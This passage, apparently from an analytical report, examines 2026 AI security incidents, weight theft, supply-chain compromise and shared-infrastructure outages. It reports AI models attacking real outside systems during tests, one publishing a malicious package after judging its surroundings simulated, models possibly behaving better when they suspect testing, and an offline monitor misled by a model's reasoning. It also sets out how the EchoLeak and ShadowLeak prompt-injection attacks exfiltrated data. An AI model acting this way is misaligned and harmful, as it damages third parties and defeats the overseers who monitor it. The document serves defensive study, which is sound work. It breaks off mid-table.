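Mythos 5 does unusually badly in both organisations' tests, which suggests that its behaviour in July was not a fluke. It is less clear that newer models have improved, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag test but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Both of those older models attacked real systems during the incidents, so a score of about 20% does not guarantee that a model is safe.

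The problem is also not limited to one company. In AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra tried this more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

When a model in a simulated test concludes that its surroundings are fake, it is right, so the test cannot show whether it would have reached the same conclusion about a real network. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag runs, every model that did severe harm had first written that at least some of its surroundings were fake. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure especially hard to interpret.

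A model may also suspect that somebody is testing its behaviour, and behave better as a result. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether those models have become safer or just better at recognising the test. The two kinds of suspicion can bias the results in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

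The percentages also depend on the design of each test. Anthropic's simulator is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and its figures count faked identities, while the AISI column counts only attempts to deliver malicious code. These differences may explain part of the gap between 31% and 1% for Opus 5.

Even a score of zero can depend on the environment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore score higher in an easier environment without any change to the model.

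### How much of the cause lies with the model

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is almost certainly true, since a model can't break into a company's systems without a connection to them. But most of the models that AISI tested on an open network attacked nobody, so an open connection was not enough on its own to cause the harm.

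The formula for joint probability helps to separate the two causes:

P(harm) = P(open connection) × P(harmful action given open connection)

In AISI's test, the first term was 1 for every model, so the differences between models come from the second, which was about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Closing the connection would have prevented 100% of the harmful runs, and replacing Mythos 5 with a model that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would have prevented about 86% of Mythos 5's harmful runs. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because each harmful run needed both faults, so there is no single percentage of the blame that belongs to the model.

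Anthropic's review doesn't supply a comparable figure. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 were runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Many of those models may never have found a connection or had any reason to look for one. AISI's one in five is a better guide to the risk of leaving Mythos 5 on an open network with a task it can't finish.

Outside commentators have emphasised different terms of the formula. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, emphasised the testers' role, describing AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" during a test with the safety filters off. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* stresses that the models had their safety training and still did not do what their developers intended. It argues that powerful models will sooner or later have the opportunity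 to attack, so the important question is whether they will take it. Willison's emphasis is useful to a tester deciding what to repair this week, while Transformer's is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model to millions of people whose networks it can't inspect.

The two terms also affect each other, because the environment can change how the model behaves. In one experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment made it impossible. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit in the same way in January, but the command was broken. Providing a working way to quit takes far less work than retraining a model, and it might have been enough in at least those two incidents.

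It probably would not have been enough for Mythos 5, whose target was still running and which had found what looked like a promising route to the flag. Part of the cause in that case was training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. The company now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averages about 4.1, and a version trained with more such tasks averages about 2.8.

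Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the bias. Because a model trains largely in simulations, it may learn to assume that it's in one whenever it is unsure. If so, the training infrastructure is part of the cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during Mythos 5's training, which counts against the idea that training directly rewarded them.

Anthropic produced nearly all of the evidence on its four incidents. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially planned to last eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR's other publications from these months don't settle what caused the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,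 2026) relied entirely on an internal Anthropic report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but this result alone doesn't establish whether that was because of the models or the test environments.

### Monitors that the model can mislead

Monitoring is another barrier, but it may fail at the same time as the model. Anthropic has an offline monitor, an AI model that reviews records after the event and flags dangerous conduct. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated as true the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

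The reasoning that leads the model to attack also leads the monitor to let the attack pass, so the two tend to fail together. Multiplying the chance of a reckless model by the monitor's usual miss rate would therefore underestimate the risk.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would cause them to miss other incidents. The same monitor caught the research model's intrusion only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either run raised a flag, would probably have caught all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. It would also produce more false alarms.

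Monitoring the connection depends less on interpreting the model's motives. Anthropic has since built monitors that stop a run when the model probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. AISI is also adding live monitoring. AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

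Cutting off internet access completely could lead testers to underestimate how dangerous an agent is, because an agent that can't download ordinary tools may perform worse in the test than it would for a real attacker. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. A simple list of approved websites would not be enough, because it would probably include PyPI, the registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package. A local, read-only copy of the registry would let agents download tools without letting them publish packages.

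## Attacks that reach the model through its infrastructure

In the cyber tests of 2026, the models used connections that were open by mistake or for convenience, and no outside attacker was involved. An attacker can deliberately create a similar combination by hiding instructions in material that the model reads, tampering with the software around the model, or stealing the weights.

### Hidden instructions and a way out

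A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has looked up as one stream of text. Prompt injection means putting instructions into that text so that the model follows them instead of the user's or the developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in an email, web page or file that the model will read later. Older websites had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into forms, and programmers dealt with it by making databases treat form input strictly as data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that this remedy doesn't work for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check against.

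An attacker who uses an injected instruction to steal data also needs some part of the surrounding software to carry that data to a place the attacker can read. Suppose the online shop's assistant reads a supplier's email containing a hidden request to list customers' phone numbers. If only the manager sees the assistant's answer, the numbers don't reach the attacker.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In the attack, which they called EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email to an employee who used Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the employer's documents. It then followed instructions in the email to put confidential details into the web address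 of an image in its answer. The program that displayed the answer loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had three barriers against this, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but Aim's email read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The display program loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that fetched material from other sites. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

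Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such a leak was possible, but not of how often attackers attempt one.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production AI system, though whether it was the first depends on what counts as a leak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on the same product that came to light in February 2024. It also began with an email and made Copilot collect information from the user's inbox, but the user then had to click a link. In both attacks, the model followed a stranger's instructions. EchoLeak was more dangerous because the infrastructure loaded images automatically, so no click was needed.

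The model does the searching for the attacker. An outsider doesn't know what a company's confidential files are called or where they are, but Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, and it can act on a vague request for the most sensitive material. The same email can therefore do more harm when the employee has broader permissions.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack used an email containing invisible instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. The request came from the AI service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software could miss it. The researchers who discovered ShadowLeak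 reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

### Why severity scores can miss a chain

Security teams often decide what to repair first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. If someone had reported the weaknesses behind EchoLeak separately, most would probably have scored low. A filter that misses an unusual kind of link matters little if the user still has to click it. Display programs normally load images, and the approved Microsoft service was meant to fetch outside material. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an email might have received no score, since it isn't an error in anyone's code. A team that repaired the highest-scoring vulnerabilities first could have left every part of the attack chain in place.

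Microsoft scored the whole chain as one vulnerability and gave it 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both records describe an attack that works over a network and requires no privileges or user action. Under the scoring formula, such a vulnerability can score 9.3 only if the assessor decides that it harms components beyond the flawed one. The two assessors may therefore have disagreed about how far the harm spreads, which is hard to judge for a chain. Neither base score reflects what Copilot can read at a particular company.

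Multiplying the barriers' failure rates can also understate the risk. Suppose each of three barriers stops 90% of the attacks its designers tried. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 should get through. This might be a fair estimate for accidents, but attackers can probe each barrier until they find a way past it, then combine those methods into one attack. That attack may then work nearly every time, as ShadowLeak did in its tests.

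Reddy and Gujral compare possible defences by reasoning alone, without running experiments. They expect that either strict limits on where images can come from or a requirement for human approval would stop the automatic leak. They don't expect labelling outside text as untrusted to be enough.

The EchoLeak paper is inconsistent about another defence, leaving outside emails out of Copilot's answers by default. Its table lists this as failing to stop the automatic leak, but its text argues that EchoLeak "fails by design" if such emails never inform answers about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions it never receives. However, an assistant that ignores outside emails can't help much with a customer's complaint.

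Blocking the route by which data leaves may inconvenience users less. Amazon fixed a similar weakness in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. This is harder for an agent like Deep Research, which has to visit web pages to do its job. An agent is exposed to this kind of attack if it reads outside text, has access to private data and can contact the internet. Removing any one of the three would stop the attack. For example, a company could have one agent search the web and another read the inbox, as long as the web agent never receives the inbox agent's output.

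### One package, many AI systems

An attacker who can't reach a company's AI system directly may be able to tamper with something the company installs. Programmers usually download some of their code as packages that other people maintain. A package usually runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so it can read that program's credentials. Model files can be dangerous too, because some formats allow a file to run code when a program opens it, and an attacker may also have altered the weights. A gateway, which passes requests from a company's programs to many models, is an especially attractive target because it holds the keys to all of them.

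LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the registry where Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is its developers' account of the attack, written while they were still investigating.

The attackers apparently got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's automated release process used Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. LiteLLM believes the attackers used credentials stolen in that compromise to reach its publishing system. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, made the same connection on a security mailing list that day.

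The attacker skipped LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded the two versions straight to PyPI. The public source code remained clean, so someone who checked it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code looked for database passwords, cloud credentials, keys to other machines and the settings where programs often keep their keys to AI services. It encrypted whatever it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. One version ran the code whenever a Python program started on the machine, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, adds that the code could spread to clusters of servers.

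People noticed the theft because the attacker had made a programming mistake. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that the code kept starting new copies of a process until the machine crashed. Without that bug, it would have been silent and might have gone on for much longer.

The attack also interfered with the warnings. FutureSearch writes that the owner's account closed a public report of the problem as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots buried the discussion in spam. It concludes that the attacker had very likely taken over the owner's accounts. If so, this was a common-cause failure, because the same stolen access let the attacker publish the malicious code and suppress the warning about it.

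LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, says they were uploaded at 10:39 and PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 that they may be affected, so companies shouldn't rely on the 40-minute figure.

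The difference matters to a company that automatically rebuilds its software with the newest version of every package. If it rebuilt once a day at a random time, it would have had about a 3% chance of rebuilding during a 40-minute window and about a 12% chance of rebuilding during a three-hour one. With hourly rebuilds, the chances would have been about 67% and 100%.

Companies could avoid the malicious versions by "pinning" the package, which means naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official ready-made server did this and was unaffected. But pinning delays security fixes, because somebody has to change the version by hand. A compromise is to wait a few days before accepting routine updates but install urgent fixes immediately. Waiting one day would have been enough in this case.

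Some companies had LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and other AI tools can install it as a component. Thapa and colleagues recommend keeping an "AI bill of materials", a list of everything an AI system depends on. They also warn about "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval or documentation, which such a list would miss.

Shared components also change how losses are distributed. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, about ten companies will have one, and the total will rarely exceed 20. If all the risk comes from one package that every company uses, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are broken into at once. In both cases, each company assessing only itself would put its risk at 1%.

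The model contributed little to the LiteLLM attack. The malicious code was an ordinary credential stealer that could have worked in any popular package. AI mattered mainly because a gateway like LiteLLM collects valuable keys in one place and many AI tools depend on it.

A more patient attacker could also have exploited the model. Anyone who controls a gateway can read the requests passing through it and change the replies. They could also insert instructions that appear to come from the developer, which a model is more likely to obey than instructions in a stranger's email. LiteLLM reported stolen credentials but not this kind of tampering, so the incident is stronger evidence that a compromised component can spread widely than that a model's faults can make the damage worse.

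### What a thief leaves behind

A thief who steals a key to an AI service can use the model only on the developer's servers, and only until the developer cancels the key. Stealing the weights removes both limits, because the thief can then run the model on other computers.

Many of a developer's safeguards run on those servers, outside the model. Classifiers block dangerous requests, usage limits slow down suspicious customers, and staff can close accounts. Someone who steals a copy of the weights avoids all of these. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so it is copied too, but the thief can weaken it with further training. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer by changing its own servers, but a developer can't repair or recall a stolen copy.

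Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights. These figures are out of date, but the gap between training and running costs is still the main reason to steal weights. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

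The harm from stealing a model depends on what the model can do. If it has no dangerous abilities, the theft is mostly a commercial loss. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon may do little harm while its safeguards work, but its theft could be catastrophic. Dangerous abilities and theft together can therefore do much more harm than either alone, and the difference grows as models improve.

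Theft probably becomes more likely too. Well-funded thieves have more reason to go after a more capable model, and AI that finds vulnerabilities may make breaking in easier. A company that improves its model without improving its security can therefore make theft both more likely and more damaging.

The size of a leading model's weights helps defenders, because the weights take up terabytes while the model's answers are short pieces of text. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets only 100 kilobytes a second leave the server, copying them out would take about 231 days. But a popular service that writes a million tokens a second has to send out about four megabytes a second, and a thief who could use that whole connection would need less than six days. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely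 useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their judgements to define five security levels. Each level describes the kind of attacker a system should be able to resist.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Independent layers of security |
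|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

The measures become much more demanding at the higher levels. SL2 includes keeping the weights on servers and off employees' own devices. At SL4, developers build the most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on ordinary software. SL5, the top level, requires a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use. In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for data centres.

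These levels are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often each type of attacker would succeed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

RAND also stresses that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. In a fault tree, the different ways of reaching the weights feed an OR gate, because a thief needs only one of them. If there are 20 independent ways in, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 33%. Closing one lowers this only to 32%, but halving the chance of each lowers it to 18%. A company that spends its whole budget on guarding its data centre may gain very little if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

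### Linking security to capability

RAND noted in 2024 that AI companies' frameworks for tying safeguards to capability thresholds did not yet include concrete security plans. It offered its security levels as a rough blueprint for such plans.

Anthropic's framework shows how the link can weaken even as it becomes more specific. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as the newest.

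The policy recommends that developers take precautions against opportunistic theft if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds, or if it could automate AI research. However, Anthropic's own plan for the new-weapons threshold promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones. For automated research, the plan includes ambitious projects to develop better security but does not promise SL4.

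Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is reasonable when applied to stopping training but less persuasive when applied to security, because good protection keeps a company's weights safe regardless of what its rivals do. But if a rival's model is just as capable and easier to steal, a thief will take that one instead, and the public will be no safer.

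Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer meets the security level that its framework recommends. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers' actual levels are not public and offers only an estimate. It also mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. If this is true of a leading model, its developer doesn't meet even the storage requirement for SL2. Secrecy is partly justified, since details of a company's defences could help attackers, but the public must then rely on the company or on outside reviewers with special access. Anthropic's current policy provides for some external reviews of its risk reports.

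### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a stricter standard than it was then meeting. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

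Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

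The delay suggests that the link between capability and security can affect a company's schedule even when the company's policy doesn't bind it. If theft is the concern, delaying training makes more sense than delaying release, because somebody can steal the weights before release. Amodei did not say which of RAND's levels Anthropic had reached or was aiming for. RAND warned that some measures for the higher levels could take years, so six weeks may be enough to close known gaps but probably not to reach SL5.

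A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that this would be a serious deception and that an employee would probably expose it. The transfer of staff also suggests that Anthropic is giving something up for the delay, although outsiders can't easily check that either.

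Amodei wants the law to require something similar of every developer. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such rules would deal with careless rivals, at least in countries that adopted them.

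### Would rivals catch up anyway?

Protecting a model from theft may seem to achieve little if competitors soon build models as good as the stolen one. Amodei's own figures partly support this objection. He writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a rival who stole a model might gain less than a year.

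RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind a model can also leak, through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

The objection is strongest when the thief is another AI company and the harm is the loss of a commercial lead. It is weaker for criminals or terrorists, who can't train a leading model themselves and gain little from a second company's model if it also has classifiers and account checks. They have to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, after which, as RAND accepts, guarding individual copies no longer has any value.

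Suppose a model's abilities become available to everyone nine months after its developer finishes training it. Someone who steals the weights on the first day can misuse them for nine months before that happens, while someone who steals them in the seventh month has about two. Security is therefore most valuable early, often before release. Nine months may also be long enough for defenders to repair software the model could attack, if they have access to the model during that time.

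A thief who stays inside the developer's network could also copy each new model as the developer finishes it. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups behind such intrusions go undiscovered for years. Theft may be harder to notice than an attack that flips bits in memory, because the developer's copy keeps working normally.

The value of preventing a theft therefore depends on how long the thief's advantage would last and how much harm the model could do in that time. The advantage is shorter if rivals catch up quickly, but a more capable model can do more damage in the same time. Preventing a nine-month lead probably justifies the cost of SL4 if the model could help a small group cause a pandemic, because a single successful misuse could be enough, but it may not if the model's worst misuse is spam.

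## Outages and shared providers

An outage stops an AI developer's service, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves it running normally. If several companies depend on the same supplier, an outage at that supplier can stop all their services at once, and a business that uses one of those services as a backup for another may lose both.

### How rivals come to share a building

Few companies can afford to own all the chips a leading model needs. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated capital cost of 35.8 billion dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, owns its chips. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, and Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, also use them. In May 2026, Anthropic also agreed to use all the capacity of another SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according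 to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

Anthropic's other suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, according to ITPro. Having several suppliers makes it less likely that one failure will stop Claude everywhere, but faults at more companies can disrupt part of the service.

Companies share networks as well as buildings. Many websites and AI services receive their visitors through Cloudflare, a company that speeds up traffic and blocks attacks. Products from one developer may also depend on a single internal service. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI applied a configuration that was incompatible with one such service, and sign-in, conversations and image generation failed intermittently across ChatGPT, the company's API and its coding agent Codex (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers reversed the change within an hour. About an hour and a half later, automated software applied it again because a bug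 had kept engineers from blocking it properly, and the products failed a second time. Codex would therefore have been an unreliable backup for ChatGPT during both outages.

Customers can easily miss these connections because they see separate brands, contracts and prices. A company might buy a writing assistant from one firm and a customer-service agent from another without knowing that both run in the same data centre.

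### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate the effect of shared causes. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry adopted in the 1970s for equipment such as backup pumps, divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) comes from shared causes that take down every copy at once. The remaining failures affect each copy independently. If each of two components is down for a fraction q of the time, then

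P(both down) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the time lost to shared failures, and the second is the time when two separate failures happen to overlap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once 0.0025% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from failures that take down both. Those shared failures take both services down 0.05% of the time (0.1 × 0.005), and their separate failures overlap about another 0.002% of the time (0.0045²). Both services are then down about 0.052% of the time, about 21 times as often as if their failures were independent.

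| Arrangement | Time per year with no service |
|---|---|
| One service | 43.8 hours |
| Two services, independent | 13 minutes |
| Two services, β = 0.1 | 4.6 hours |
| Three services, β = 0.1 | 4.4 hours |
| Two services, β = 0.05 | 2.4 hours |

Adding a third service reduces downtime by only about 11 minutes a year, because in the model a shared failure takes down all three. Halving β reduces it by more than two hours. So a company that already has two AI services should find out what they have in common before paying for a third, and add one only if it doesn't depend on the shared supplier.

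The table also shows that an imperfect backup is still valuable. Even if the two services share a tenth of their failures, adding the second removes about 90% of the downtime. But it would be a mistake to rely on the 13-minute figure for work that must never stop for hours.

In this calculation, β has to be the shared fraction of downtime, so estimating it by counting outages can give the wrong answer. If a tenth of outages are shared but last three times as long as the others, β is 0.25, and both services are down at the same time for about 11 hours a year. Most companies will have seen only a few shared outages, so their estimates of β will be rough.

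### OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026

At 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, routine network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of a region, because the provider's maintenance system included more network devices than it should have (OpenAI, 2026). Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depended on failed or timed out, so some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex got errors. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere at about 8:49, and the provider had restored the network by about 11:26.

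A second wave of disruption followed when the provider's automated protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service) activated across more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. Engineers had to get the provider to lift the protection and raise some network limits. The last services recovered at about 14:26, three hours after the original fault was repaired.

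OpenAI did not explain what set off the protection. One plausible trigger is the traffic engineers had redirected, together with users returning all at once, since a sudden surge can look like an attack. Attack protection had already made an outage worse in July 2024, when a real attack triggered the defences of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and a bug in those defences amplified the damage, SecurityWeek reported.

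OpenAI did not name the provider either, but it was very probably Azure. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) reports that an Azure region failed in the same minute after the same kind of maintenance error, and that Microsoft completed its rollback at 11:26.

The Azure region had two redundant paths to the wider network, a safety check to confirm that one of them would stay open, and software to undo a bad change, but all three failed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), a post on a blog about software failures, quotes Microsoft's explanation. The safety check approved the maintenance because it examined each device separately and did not account for the effect of all of them going offline together. The recovery software detected the failures and repeatedly tried to reverse them, but it needed the connection that the maintenance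 had cut.

One oversized maintenance request got past all four of these barriers, even though multiplying their failure rates would have given a tiny probability of losing the region.

The cause was also hard to find. The physical links still looked healthy, and the repair had never begun because the preparations for it had failed. Engineers therefore did not connect the repair with the outage at first, even though they had stopped all physical work in the region.

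### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Shared infrastructure can also fail because of an AI component inside it. Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists the traits, or "features", it uses. On 18 November 2025, a faulty version of this file disrupted a large part of the web for about three hours.

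Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change that engineers made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC to control access more precisely. The query that produced the feature file had been written on the assumption that it would return results from only one set of tables. After the change it also returned results from a second set, so the file listed many features twice. The file usually had about 60 features, and the traffic software had room for 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed instead of rejecting it, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages. X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the services affected, according to ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring business. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06.

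The model had not made a mistake. Most of these websites did not need a bot score to display a page, but the program that carried their traffic also calculated the scores. Cloudflare sends out a new feature file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. Sending it to a few machines first might have exposed the fault safely, but it would have delayed protection against new bots. Afterwards, Cloudflare said it would check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, and add more switches for turning features off across its network.

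Two things misled the engineers. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. Because another company hosted the page and it did not depend on Cloudflare, some of the team suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network.

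### When a safety check is unreachable

OpenAI's July outage disrupted requests including those for image moderation, which checks whether a picture breaks the rules, for example by showing abuse. OpenAI did not say whether its software blocked pictures, let them through or held them while the check was unreachable, so there is no evidence either way on whether harmful images got through. Developers can also use OpenAI's moderation in their own products, where each developer's software would have determined what happened to the pictures.

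When a security check fails, it can block whatever it was meant to check, which engineers call "failing closed", or let it through, which they call "failing open". Cloudflare products did both in November 2025. Access, which controls who can sign in to a company's internal applications, failed closed, so nobody whose sign-in failed reached an application. The email security product failed partly open. It kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, because it had lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations. Both choices are sensible, since a company would rather lock employees out for two hours than let strangers in, and would rather receive some extra spam than no mail.

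Some systems fail in a way nobody chose. During one outage, Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and only the new version crashed. The old version kept running, but it gave every request a bot score of zero instead of raising an error to show that the score was missing. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

The choice between blocking and allowing depends on how common harmful content is and how much damage it does. Suppose one image in 1,000 is harmful. Blocking everything during an outage means refusing 999 acceptable images for each harmful one stopped, so allowing everything does less damage on average unless a harmful image does at least 999 times as much damage as a wrongly refused one. Allowing everything might therefore be better for mildly offensive pictures, but it would not be for images of child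 abuse, or for an agent's commands when one bad command could delete a company's records.

But the figure of one in 1,000 comes from ordinary days. If people learn that a check fails open, they can save their worst material for an outage or try to cause one. If harmful images rose to one in 50, blocking every image would mean refusing only 49 acceptable images for each harmful one.

Losing the check on a model's output is dangerous only when the rest of the system still works, because a stopped model produces no output to check. Partial outages are therefore more worrying than complete ones. July's outage was partial, and some requests succeeded while others could not reach the services they depended on. Running the check on the same machines as the model would make the two more likely to stop together. This common-cause failure would be an advantage unless the shared fault corrupted the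 model's answers instead of stopping them.

When a check is down, designers can often avoid having to either block everything or allow everything. The system can hold an image until the check is back, or use a simpler check that runs locally. An agent could keep reading files but wait before taking any action that can't be undone. Designers should also disconnect the check on purpose to see what the system does, since it may not behave as planned.

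### Three services down on 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed on the same morning in September 2026. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
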